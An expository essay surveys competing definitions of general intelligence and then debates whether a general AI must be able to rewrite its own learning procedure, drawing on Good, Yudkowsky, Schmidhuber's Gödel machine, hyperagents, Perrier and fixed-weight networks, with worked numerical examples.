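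Any learner's curve flattens when little is left to learn, but a child who has mastered long division has not become less intelligent. The slope therefore reflects intelligence only when a system has something to learn, and a tester cannot measure intelligence from an arbitrary stretch of the curve. Under Wang's more cautious rule for comparing systems, a system is more intelligent if, all else being equal, it adapts faster to changes in its environment, accepts more kinds of input, or uses its resources more efficiently. He admits that this rule cannot rank every pair of systems.

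Wang supports his definition in *Types of intelligence* by imagining a meeting with aliens. He argues that we would judge their intelligence by whether they could adapt to something new, not by whether they could pass for human or do our jobs, since they would have evolved in other conditions. He suggests keeping the word "intelligence" for this general ability and calling its particular results "skill" or "expertise". He expects designers to supply the core machinery that makes learning possible, and he would keep it fixed.

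Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI*, tried to turn this position into a definition that most of the field could accept. He takes as axioms that an intelligent system can learn and that it has limited computing resources. He then defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment using limited resources, and general intelligence as the same ability in an open environment, where the problems aren't fixed in advance and later experience may contradict what the system has learned. He deliberately leaves open everything else that researchers argue about, such as whether a mind needs emotions or symbolic reasoning, and groups these questions under "principles".

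Xu's "limited" is weaker than Wang's "insufficient". A company that trains a network on a fixed set of photographs has a limited number of computers, but it may have enough for the job. Xu therefore counts ordinary machine learning as intelligent during training, but not once developers stop the learning and put the network to use. He says a calculator is never intelligent, though a microbe may have some intelligence if it can learn. His consensus does not include everybody, because the first axiom already decides the main question. Legg and Hutter could not agree to that axiom, because they would accept an enormous table of answers as intelligent.

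### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The third version dates from February 2026. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, make five claims:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful sense.
2. An AI can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither companies nor academics agree on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
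5. Researchers should aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead. This goal favours AI that learns from unlabelled data and builds an internal model of how the world behaves.

Goldfeder and colleagues define a system as having Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to theirs, but object to his advice to measure AI against humans. They point out that programs that improve by playing against themselves can overtake people without imitating them, so measuring AI against humans may set the target too low.

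Goldfeder and colleagues measure a system by how fast it learns. They think this is easier than measuring competence, which would need an endless list of tasks. That is only partly true, because a tester still has to choose which new tasks to time, and a system that learns protein chemistry quickly may be slow to learn carpentry. They limit the choice to tasks with "utility", which they leave others to define. Terman's 1921 objection to Stern's definition therefore also applies to theirs. Chollet's formula has the same gap, but makes it explicit as ω, a value that the tester must supply.

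Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. This is compatible with a definition that requires adaptation to any human task if one broad learner can turn itself into, or produce, many narrow experts. Chollet's division between a learning system and the programs it produces works this way. But someone still has to build a learner broad enough to handle both proteins and laundry.

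### A fixed program and a learner

Suppose a company needs software to send customers' letters to the right department. One program uses rules that an engineer wrote. It sorts 80% of letters correctly from the first day and never changes. Another sorts 10% correctly at first, reaches 70% after twenty corrected examples, and then stays there.

| Definition | Which is more intelligent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
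| Legg and Hutter | The fixed program, on this task alone | It earns more at every point, though other environments could reverse the ranking |
| Chollet | The learner, if 70% counts as solving the task | The fixed program started with the solution, so its generalisation difficulty is about zero |
| Wang | The learner | Its slope averages 3 points per example, against 0 |
| Xu | The learner, while it is learning | A program that cannot learn has no intelligence |
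| Goldfeder and colleagues | The learner | It acquires a skill quickly, but it lacks Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence if clerks get 75% right |

Chollet's verdict depends on the level of skill required. If the company needs 80%, the learner never reaches that level and scores zero, while the fixed program still scores about zero. He therefore advises comparing systems only at a level that all of them can reach. The verdict also depends on accounting for priors. Counting only the examples each program needed would favour the fixed one, since it needed none.

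The flat line at 80 is also ambiguous, because the program may be unable to learn or may already know nearly everything it could learn from the letters. To find out which, the company would have to change something. Suppose it reorganises its departments after 100 letters, and the fixed program's accuracy drops to 30% and stays there. The learner drops back to 10% and climbs to 70% again over the next twenty letters. If its climb is steady, it gets about 8 of those twenty right and 56 of the remaining eighty. The fixed program led by 80 to 64 after the first hundred letters, but over all 200 the learner sorts 128 correctly and the fixed program 110. A tester who counts only correct letters would now prefer the learner too, so the definitions that gave different results for the first hundred letters give the same result for the two hundred.

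### Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder and colleagues' first claim had already caused a public argument. In late 2025 LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports his argument that we seem general to ourselves because we can only think of problems our minds can grasp, and there are many others we cannot imagine. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his main example, chess, which he said humans are bad at because they lack the memory and speed to search many possible lines of play.

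Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it learns. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and so could in principle learn anything computable. As for chess, he found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

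Goldfeder and colleagues answered that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain could in principle compute anything, a real brain has finite memory, time and attention, and it can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. With just ten yes-or-no inputs, there are already far more possible rules than anyone could learn. The inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024, or about 10^308, different rules for assigning a yes or no to each combination.

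This count is weak evidence that people's intelligence is narrow, because nearly all those rules have no pattern. To know one, a person would have to memorise up to 1,024 separate answers, and even a more intelligent mind could not compress them. Hassabis's argument is weak too, because being able to run every program is different from being able to find the right one. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can also carry out any computation, but it learns nothing without software.

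Chollet had given better evidence of human specialisation in 2019. People can find a near-optimal short route through a small number of points on a map, apparently by using perception. If the goal is instead to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They cope well with puzzles in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Both tasks are structured, not random, and a short program can handle them. Chollet compares the mind to the human body, which evolved for the savanna and can also climb mountains and play basketball, but could not survive for long on Venus. He therefore treats generality as a matter of degree.

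*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about AI risk, also treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. Falcons dive faster and sperm whales dive deeper than any unaided human, but people have outdone both with machines they designed. The essay advises judging generality by how much a system learns instead of how much it knows. For example, a newcomer to a town who memorises the turns to the shops and the office may be quicker on those routes than one who studies the map, but the one who studies the map can also find a way round a traffic jam.

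If generality comes in degrees, LeCun and Hassabis mostly disagree about the word "general". Both accept that humans cannot do everything and that they learn much that evolution did not prepare them for. LeCun's examples show that a machine could be more general than a person, or general in a different way. But a person's ability to learn is still far broader than Deep Blue's, so the examples do not show that breadth is an illusion.

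### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A simple prediction problem shows why. Suppose a lamp shows red or green each day, and a forecaster who has seen three days must predict the fourth. Whatever the first three colours were, one of the sixteen possible four-day sequences continues with red and one with green. If all sixteen are equally likely, guessing "the same as yesterday" is right half the time, and so are guessing "the opposite of yesterday" and tossing a coin.

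But if the lamp repeats its last colour nine times in ten, "the same as yesterday" is right 90% of the time and its opposite 10%. The theorem still holds, but it no longer describes the forecaster's case, because the sequences are not equally likely. Chollet points out that the theorem gives every possible problem the same weight, while our universe has particular laws and produces only some kinds of problem. He concludes that a learner must make assumptions about its data, and that people learn efficiently because they are born with suitable ones, for example that objects do not suddenly vanish.

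Goldfeder and colleagues go further and say that any definition of AGI that covers everything computable is infeasible, because no single method is best for every problem. This follows if a general system has to be the best at each task, but not if it only has to do well over a range of tasks that share some structure. The theorem also doesn't count against Legg and Hutter's measure, because that measure doesn't weight all environments equally.

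In the same paper, Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system which divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has none left for each. This is a good argument against preparing for every task in advance, but a learner spends its energy on the tasks it meets, and it can use what it learned from one in the next. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share a structure and can do harm when they compete. As an example of successful specialisation they give AlphaFold, which made large gains by concentrating on the shapes of proteins. *If Anyone Builds It* gives an example on the other side, in which a variant of the algorithm that mastered Go went on to break records in chess. How much a system gains by specialising therefore has to be tested by experiment.

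The theorem also cannot settle whether a general system must revise its own learning procedure. A program that rewrites part of itself is still, taken as a whole, a program, so the same average applies to it. The fact that any fixed procedure does badly on some problems is therefore no reason to favour a program that can change its procedure.

### Fast learners that know nothing

One objection to all these definitions is that they can rank a system that learns quickly but knows little above one that does useful work. For example, a brilliant newborn could rank above a doctor, even though the doctor is more useful to a hospital. In a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest that success at tasks should count for slightly more than he allows, which they say would bring his definition closer to how people talk about clever animals and human experts.

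Wang accepts that in an environment that never changes, or changes predictably, an instinctive system is more stable and efficient, and flexibility can only make things worse. He defines intelligence as a quality that a system may have, and does not claim that more of it is always better. Even an intelligent system may fail to adapt in time, because it can rely only on past experience.

Chollet's formula partly answers the objection. A system gets no credit for a task until it reaches the required skill, so one that learns fast but always stops below that level scores zero. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence goes further by requiring the learner to end up better than humans. Both definitions therefore include competence, but they measure it after learning rather than before. A buyer still needs to know how well a system works today, and learning speed does not measure that.

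### Counting what a trained model already knows

Nobody can exactly calculate the values for priors and experience that the formula requires, and the same is true of Legg and Hutter's score. Chollet admits that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, listing the knowledge that a test assumes, and setting tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. He built the ARC puzzles on these principles.

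Learning efficiency is harder to measure in language models. Suppose a model trained on a large part of the internet learns an unfamiliar card game from three examples. It may be learning very efficiently, or it may have read a hundred descriptions of similar games and used the examples only to recognise which one it was playing. Chollet's formula counts only prior information that is relevant to the solution, so applying it would require knowing which of the billions of pages were relevant. Keeping the test secret stops the model from memorising the answers, but we still don't know how much relevant information it already had, which is the formula's P.

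It is also unclear whether the original training counts as priors or as experience. If testers treat the trained model as the starting point, the training is part of P, which can never exceed 1. If they start measuring before training, it is part of E, and a slow learner that needed to see the same fact many times could have an E well above 1 and a much lower score. In Chollet's basic set-up, a system begins each task with only its built-in priors, though he says the formula could also cover lifelong learning.

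The learning procedure raises a similar difficulty. Chollet does not want to penalise a system for being good at learning, which is what he is trying to measure. He therefore separates knowledge about the world from built-in strategies for acquiring it, but he concedes that the line is partly subjective. The brain's navigation machinery could count as either, and so could a learning procedure that starts by assuming that objects persist.

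*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this one ratio, and raises the question of which kind of efficiency Chollet means. He means efficient use of information, but he lists other kinds that a tester might prefer, such as efficiency in time, computation, energy or the risk involved in gaining experience. These kinds of efficiency can rank systems differently. For example, one program might learn a task from 20 examples in an hour, and another from 2,000 examples in a minute. Chollet's formula would tend to favour the first, while Goldfeder and colleagues' "speed" could favour either, depending on whether it means examples or minutes. Their measure also doesn't adjust for prior knowledge, so a model whose developers trained it on similar tasks would seem to learn quickly.

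These problems rule out an exact score for a large model. A tester can still measure how performance rises with each example on a task that is new to the developers, and report what the model had access to beforehand. This information is enough to compare two versions of a model with the same training, but comparing a model with a person involves much guesswork.

### Learning as one more task

Supporters of the competence view can answer that learning is also a task at which a system can succeed or fail. Hendrycks and colleagues' card-sorting item already tests learning. A tester could add a hundred such items, and the learning view would then amount to the competence view with a particular choice of tasks.

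Chollet comes close to agreeing, since he says that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it is a "meta-task" that requires the system to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. Xu also notes that adaptability eventually appears as performance. If supporters of both views accept tests of this kind, they will recommend many of the same experiments.

Legg and Hutter still differ from Chollet over whether it matters how a system came by its ability. Two agents could behave identically in every environment even if one started with almost no relevant knowledge and the other had most of the solutions built in but revealed them only at the pace at which the first one learned. Legg and Hutter would give both agents the same score because they judge only results. Chollet would rank the first higher because it achieved the same results with less prior knowledge. If the test covered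 every environment, it is hard to see what practical difference his ranking would make.

The difference matters in real tests, which cover far less. A developer could train a system on thousands of card-sorting games with hidden rules. The system would learn the next such game very quickly, partly because it had become familiar with the kinds of rules that testers invent. It might lose that speed if the developer gave it a faulty engine instead of cards. Training on the tasks in a test can inflate a score for learning, just as it inflates a score for competence, unless the tester also changes the kind of thing the system has to learn.

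## The view that general AI must be able to revise how it learns

Neither Wang nor Chollet requires a learner to revise its own learning procedure. Other researchers think that a machine that cannot revise how it learns will eventually stop improving or need people to improve it. Some of them consider this ability part of general intelligence itself, while others claim only that it would be useful. Most of their arguments support the second claim better than the first.

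### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known early argument that machine intelligence could improve itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

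If people built the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can presumably design something better than itself. But its successor might be only slightly better, and the next improvement might be even smaller. The argument is therefore a reason to expect improvement, but concluding that there will be an explosion requires a further assumption about the size of each step.

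Good's machine also doesn't have to change itself. It could build a successor from scratch and leave its own code and learning procedure unchanged. Self-modification is hard to distinguish from building a successor when a program replaces nearly all of its own code, and the main difference is whether the old version keeps running.

Good believed that designers would need to understand the human brain or human thought better before they could build an ultraintelligent machine, and much of his paper is about how the brain stores memories and meanings. He still thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes this forecast in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He also quotes Good's condition, which people often leave out, that the machine would be the last invention people need make only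 if it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vinge objected that an ultraintelligent machine would not be anyone's tool.

### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the whole process inside one program, which he called a seed AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. The term was in use by November 1999, when Yudkowsky argued about it on a mailing list. *Seed AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, adds that the program would rewrite its source code without human help. It could start with very little intelligence, so its designers' main job would be to get the starting conditions right.

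Self-understanding is in the definition because a program that edited its code blindly would usually break it. Yudkowsky thought an AI has to master any subject in a fixed order, first representing it, then noticing patterns in it, then understanding it, and only then inventing. To improve its own memory system, for example, the AI would first need a way to describe the code. It might then notice that one routine runs thousands of times an hour, but it would have to work out what the routine is for before it could design a faster replacement.

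Yudkowsky thought the most likely future was one in which a single seed AI became superintelligent very quickly. Only some of his reasons for expecting AI to pass the human level fast involve self-modification. He also argued that an AI could gain from extra hardware and that transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. Someone could accept his forecast and still doubt that revising the learning procedure is the essential part.

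### How the Gödel machine works

Two years later, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea of a self-rewriting program mathematically in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He objected that existing learning algorithms improve a program's behaviour through experience but cannot improve themselves in a theoretically sound way, so people have to invent better algorithms and prove that they work. He wanted a machine that could do this itself.

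The machine takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. It starts with two programs running side by side. One is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the machine's own code. The process has four steps:

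1. The designers write down axioms. These describe how the hardware gets from one state to the next, what code the machine starts with, whatever the designers know about the environment, and how much each computation costs. They also define a utility function, the quantity that the machine should maximise, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
2. The proof searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs line by line and propose rewrites. A technique can add a line only if the line is an axiom, follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or records something the machine has observed in its own memory.
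3. After a technique asks for a check, the machine looks at the last line of the proof. It needs a theorem that switching to the proposed rewrite at a stated time gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
4. If that time has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the problem solver, the axioms, the utility function and the proof searcher.

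In symbols, the theorem in step 3 is:

u(state at time t, switch on) > u(state at time t, switch off)

Here u is the utility function. The two states differ only in one bit, the switch, which determines whether the rewrite runs. The machine can contain axioms that describe its own code because, as Schmidhuber points out, a program can include everything needed to print itself.

The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, so it does not need to calculate either one. If a rewrite would double the speed of one part of the searcher and take negligible time to install, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without knowing how much reward it will collect in total. Small rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones. In Schmidhuber's example, a robot that needs to eat has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to plan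 the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should change its plan for the evening and leave now.

### How the proof searcher divides its time

The first proof searcher has no information about which techniques will succeed, so it gives shorter ones more time. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique of two instructions has a weight of 1/100, and one of ten has a weight of 1/10,000,000,000. The search runs in phases. In phase *i*, the searcher runs each technique whose weight is at least 2^(−*i*), and the number of steps it gives that technique is the weight times 2^*i*.

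Suppose a technique of two instructions has a weight of 1/100 and would find a useful proof in 1,000 steps. It first gets that many steps in phase 17, because a hundredth of 2^17 is about 1,311. The weights of all the techniques add up to at most 1, so the techniques together take at most 2^*i* steps in phase *i* and about 262,000 by the end of phase 17. If a harder problem required 2,000 steps, the search would take one more phase and about twice as long in total. The search is slower than running the right technique alone by a factor that depends on the technique's weight but does not grow as the problems get harder.

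Computer scientists call such a method optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. For a technique of ten instructions, the constant is at least 10 billion. Schmidhuber makes the same complaint about earlier methods with fixed searchers, including AIXI(t,l), Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXI(t,l) checks every possible proof up to a chosen length before taking its first action. A computer that checked a billion possible proofs per second would need about 40 trillion years to check all of the roughly 10^30 strings of 100 bits.

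A fixed searcher can never avoid this overhead. A Gödel machine could start with AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver and try to prove that it should do something else. If all the reward in some environment comes from pressing a lever, and the axioms make this plain, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the long preparation and start pressing. The machine can also speed up its searcher if it can prove that the change is worthwhile.

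### In what sense the rewrites are optimal

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal". Leaving the code alone means continuing to search, so the machine compares each rewrite with everything its present searcher would go on to find. It can therefore accept the first improvement it finds without getting stuck with a mediocre one.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 unit of reward per hour. It finds a rewrite that takes two hours to install, during which it earns nothing, and then doubles its rate. Suppose it can also prove that 100 more hours of searching will find another rewrite that takes two hours to install and triples the original rate.

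| Choice | Reward over the 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Leave the code alone and keep searching | 100 × 1 + 898 × 3 = 2,794 |
| Double the rate now and keep the searcher | 98 × 2 + 898 × 3 = 2,890 |
| Double the rate now and delete the searcher | 998 × 2 = 1,996 |

The machine can make the second choice, but it cannot validly prove that deleting the searcher is better than waiting. Deleting the searcher could still be right if nothing better than doubling would ever turn up and the searcher used computing time that the solver needed. Schmidhuber repeats in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) that even a rewrite that destroys the searcher can be globally optimal. In an environment where reward comes from performing one simple action forever, the machine may do best by making itself less intelligent.

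This optimality depends on four things: the utility function, the axioms, the available resources (such as memory and remaining time), and the initial proof searcher. The rewrites are best only for the goal that the designers wrote down, and the machine can change that goal only after proving that the change is better according to the old one. The axioms must be consistent, and they must also be true for the proof to hold in the real world. If the machine in the example has a battery that actually dies after three hours, the doubling rewrite earns 2 units instead of 3. Even if a far better program exists, the machine can accept a mediocre rewrite and still be "globally optimal" in Schmidhuber's sense if the present searcher would never find the better program in time.

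The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. A Gödel machine that never finds a suitable proof keeps its original code, however bad. Schmidhuber's group had earlier built learners that modified their own learning rules without proofs and undid changes that had not been followed by faster reward. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory because it can justify a change before trying it.

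Schmidhuber says the machine does not need another level that improves the improver, or another above that, because a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile already accounts for its effects on all later rewrites. This reduces the levels to one, a result that people who argue against fixed improvement procedures often want.

### The argument that a fixed procedure sets a ceiling

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, apply this argument to present-day AI agents. Their premise is that when one program modifies another, the modifier's own design limits the improvements it can make. Developers could add a third program to improve the modifier, but the third program would be fixed and set a new limit, as would any program added after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the part which proposes changes must be able to change itself.

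Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and tests the results instead of proving anything. A fixed step uses past test results to write the instruction for the next change. This works fairly well for coding because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself. But getting better at writing poetry does not necessarily help an agent edit code. In a "hyperagent", the part that does the tasks and the part that proposes changes belong to the same editable program, so the system can rewrite both. Zhang and colleagues report gains outside coding from this arrangement.

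In the temperature tracker, a ceiling of this kind limits how fast the setting *a* changes, but not the value it finally reaches. Suppose *a* is 0.1, a sudden jump calls for 0.5, and a fixed rule raises *a* by 10% whenever errors suggest that the tracker is lagging. The tracker needs 17 increases to reach 0.5, whereas it would need four with a rule that raises *a* by 50%. A program that could edit the 10% figure might therefore adapt sooner, but the slower rule still reaches 0.5.

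A more flexible improvement procedure may not rule out any program. Zhang and colleagues note that their hyperagents write Python, which can express any program a computer can run. But a fixed procedure that writes Python can also propose any program. It may lack the ability to find good programs quickly, which can matter a great deal in practice but is a weaker limit than the argument suggests.

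The hyperagents also have fixed parts. In the main experiments, the weights of the underlying language model are frozen, and people choose the evaluation method and the rule for selecting which agents to modify. Zhang and colleagues accept that a fully self-referential system should be able to change both the evaluation method and the selection rule. By their own argument, any part that stays fixed may still limit the system.

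Even if the argument is sound, a system must be able to revise how it learns only if it is to keep improving without limit. Most people would still call a system general if it could learn any human job in a day but never improved further. The argument would make this ability part of general intelligence only if "general" meant able to improve without limit, which neither Legg and Hutter nor Chollet requires.

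### The argument that gains compound

Suppose a system scores 10 on some scale and gains 1 point in each round of improvement. After 20 rounds it scores 30. A second system also starts at 10 and gains 1 point in the first round, but each round makes it 10% better at improving itself, so it gains 1.1 points in the second round and 1.21 in the third. After 20 rounds it scores about 67. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually mean this second kind of growth.

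This argument assumes that a system can acquire the ability to improve itself, that a gain in that ability leads to larger later gains, and that the returns don't shrink too quickly. The third assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose the first round makes a system 10% better at improving itself, the next makes it 5% better, the next 2.5%, and so on. After 20 rounds it scores only about 34, slightly more than the system whose procedure was fixed, even though its own procedure improved every round.

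In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later restated Good's argument as a question about the returns from reinvesting intelligence in producing more intelligence. He treats the size of those returns as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues found that improvements learned in one setting could build on further improvements in another, but say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating or unlimited progress. Researchers can also test whether improvements compound in organisations that use AI to build AI, where people still do some of the work.

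Compounding improvements would make self-modification very useful, perhaps decisive in a race between two developers. But they have no bearing on whether the slower system is intelligent. A student who learns at a steady pace and one whose learning speeds up may both be able to learn everything in a course.

### The argument from autonomy

Schmidhuber's complaint about existing algorithms leads to a different argument, based on autonomy. If a system's learning procedure stops working well, and the system cannot revise it, people have to. The system then depends on its designers for one of the most important parts of intelligence. If general intelligence requires autonomy, such a system is not generally intelligent.

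This is the argument that could make self-modification part of the definition of general intelligence, because it starts from a claim about what the term should mean. The highest level in *How Far Are We From AGI* requires this kind of autonomy. But someone who defines intelligence by performance can reject the first premise. A surgeon who depends on other people for instruments and training can still be a good surgeon, and a company may prefer an AI that leaves it to staff to change how it learns.

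The argument also assumes that the original learning procedure will one day be inadequate. If people designed one good enough for everything the system met, nobody would need to redesign it, and the system would be as autonomous as one that could revise its own procedure. Parents choose their child's first school, but we do not call the child dependent for life because of that.

It is also unclear how much independence is enough. The Gödel machine can rewrite all its software, but people wrote the axioms and the utility function it uses to evaluate its first rewrite. It can change its goals only if the change is an improvement by its current goals. If autonomy means not depending on designers' choices, the Gödel machine lacks it too. If autonomy only means that a system can continue without further help, a good fixed learner might qualify.

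### The argument that an open world defeats any fixed procedure

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, notes that many theories consider systems more adaptive if they can modify their own architecture. The argument is that new kinds of problem keep appearing, and designers cannot foresee them all. Any learning procedure suits some problems and not others, so a system that always uses the same one will eventually meet a problem it cannot solve. Being able to revise the procedure gives the system a chance to recover.

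Neither the No Free Lunch theorem nor the fact that every fixed procedure fails somewhere is a reason to favour programs that revise themselves. Suppose a program predicts each day whether a lamp will be red or green, and the lamp's owner has a copy of the program. The owner runs the copy and sets the lamp to the colour it didn't predict, so the program is always wrong. If the program rewrites its learning procedure, the copy does the same, so the program is still always wrong.

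A more modest version of the argument is limited to the changes that systems actually meet. For example, the tracker that averaged all readings since the last jump could handle a slow drift if it were able to replace that rule. But its designers could instead have given it several rules and a fixed method for choosing between them. Whether that is enough depends on whether systems keep meeting changes that no such method can handle.

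The view also depends on whether a self-revising system can identify what has gone wrong. If its way of learning no longer works, it may misinterpret the evidence it needs to find a better one. It might need another part, such as a separate test or a store of past cases, that still works after the main procedure has failed. A Gödel machine in this position would adopt a replacement only if it found a proof from its axioms that the replacement was better.

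If the argument were sound, general AI would in practice have to be able to revise how it learns, because no fixed learning procedure would keep working in an open world. This ability would still not be part of the meaning of general intelligence, since a fixed system that somehow coped with every new problem would also count as general.

### What self-modification as a requirement would mean for people

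The strongest claim in this debate concerns superintelligence, which goes beyond general intelligence. According to Perrier, the theories he discusses treat self-modification as a "necessary feature" of artificial superintelligence. He finds this view understandable, because the things we call intelligent tend to modify themselves a good deal. But he thinks that a system free to change everything about itself may lose whatever makes it the same system from one moment to the next.

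Perrier argues that an operation can modify a system only if some part of the system stays the same while it happens. Otherwise, nobody can say what has been modified. In John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, for instance, the machine copies a description of itself, which stays unchanged during the copying. Perrier is concerned with systems that could also edit their evaluators, their models of themselves and the tests they use to recognise themselves.

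To make this precise, Perrier represents an update and the labelling of a system's parts as mathematical operations and asks whether their order matters. Suppose a system has two parts with values 3 and 5, and labelling multiplies the first value by 1 and the second by 2. An update that doubles the first value gives (6, 10) whether the labelling comes before or after it. If the update instead swaps the two parts, labelling first gives (10, 3) and labelling second gives (5, 6). Because the order changes the result, the swap has disturbed the distinction between the parts. Perrier proves that this disturbance carries over to any description the system builds from those distinctions, unless its effects cancel out.

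The Gödel machine avoids part of this problem because each version evaluates a rewrite using its current utility function and axioms, even if the rewrite then replaces them. After many rewrites, however, the machine may share no code with the original, and whether it is still the same machine depends on how one defines "the same". This is a bigger problem for claims about a superintelligence's lasting identity or goals than for the claim that it could be very capable.

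General intelligence might not require self-modification, even if superintelligence does. People are the usual example of general intelligence, and it is far from obvious that they can rewrite the procedure by which their brains learn. Yudkowsky has remarked that someone could conceivably claim that self-programming minds have general intelligence and human brains do not, though he had never seen anyone do so. He uses the term for the ability that lets people learn a huge variety of things that evolution did not build into them.

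Anyone who makes self-modification part of the definition must therefore accept this odd conclusion or show that people modify themselves in the required sense. Whether they do may depend on whether learning how to study counts, or only a change to the brain's underlying learning rules. Schmidhuber considers whether humans might be Gödel machines that work with probabilities instead of certain proofs, and writes, "We do not know. We think they better be."

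## The view that a fixed learning procedure is enough

People who defend a fixed learning procedure expect a general system's knowledge and skills to change constantly, while the procedure that turns experience into those changes stays as its designers built it. AIXI, which never alters its formula, is the theoretical extreme of this position, and Pei Wang has been building a practical system on the same principle since the 1990s. Other supporters rely on the theory of computation, experiments with neural networks, or the history of AI research.

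### One program that can run all the others

In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation if someone gave it a description of it as input. An interpreter does the same job on an ordinary computer. It reads another program as data and performs that program's instructions one by one. The interpreter itself never changes, however many programs it runs.

Rewriting its own code does not expand the range of things a system can compute, because a program with a fixed interpreter can keep a whole self-editing program in memory and imitate it step by step. For example, if the self-editing program replaces its method of sorting letters with a better one, the fixed program can store the better method and run it from then on, so the two programs give the same answers. This works for any series of edits, including edits to the method of editing.

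In the 2012 editorial *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, including Wang, make the underlying point that a program at one level of a computer can be data at another. In his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang concludes that a system can normally make any change it needs in its behaviour by changing data. He adds that a system can easily be allowed to edit its own code in languages such as Lisp, where programs and data look almost the same. Editing the code correctly is hard, because a mistake in code is much more dangerous than a mistake in data.

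Imitation takes extra time. If the interpreter needs 50 machine steps for each instruction, a job of a million instructions takes 50 million steps. A system that rewrote the job in the machine's own language might finish 50 times faster. Theorists often ignore this factor because it does not grow with the length of the job, but it matters for a robot that has one second to avoid a car.

Wang's opponents can draw a better reply from his own account of skills. He writes that a system with unlimited knowledge and resources would gain nothing by combining simple actions into a skill, since it could always work out the sequence from scratch. A real system gains a great deal, because it lacks the resources to plan everything one action at a time. Rewriting the core could help in the same way. A new inference rule might reach only answers that the old rules could also reach, but reach them today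 instead of in a century. Universality refutes the claim that some behaviours are impossible for any fixed program, but it doesn't answer Schmidhuber's complaint that fixed proof searchers are far too slow.

### How a network with fixed weights can learn

Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that a neural network can learn without changing its weights. Neural networks would otherwise look like a counterexample to the view that a fixed learning procedure is enough, since people usually describe their learning as a change in the weights. The theorem shows that a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate the learning algorithm of a network whose weights change. In a recurrent network, activity from one step feeds into the next and so acts as a memory. The theorem covered most of the networks and algorithms then in use. As a demonstration, Cotter and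 Conwell converted a network that learned by backpropagation, the standard training method, into a fixed-weight system.

The temperature tracker from the first section shows why this is possible. Treat its estimate as the only weight of a very small network, which always outputs that weight. Ordinary training changes the weight by *a* × (reading − weight), which is the tracker's formula. Now treat the estimate as the activity of a recurrent network with one unit. The same formula, rearranged, becomes:

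new activity = (1 − *a*) × old activity + *a* × reading

If *a* is 0.1, this second network has fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1. When the readings jump from 0 to 10, both networks output 1.0 after one reading and 1.9 after two. The first network learns by changing its weight and the second learns with fixed weights, but nobody could distinguish them by their outputs. Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, describe the general equivalence between learning algorithms and systems of equations with fixed coefficients. The fixed network must be larger, because exactly imitating the training of a million weights requires it to hold a million changing numbers in its activity.

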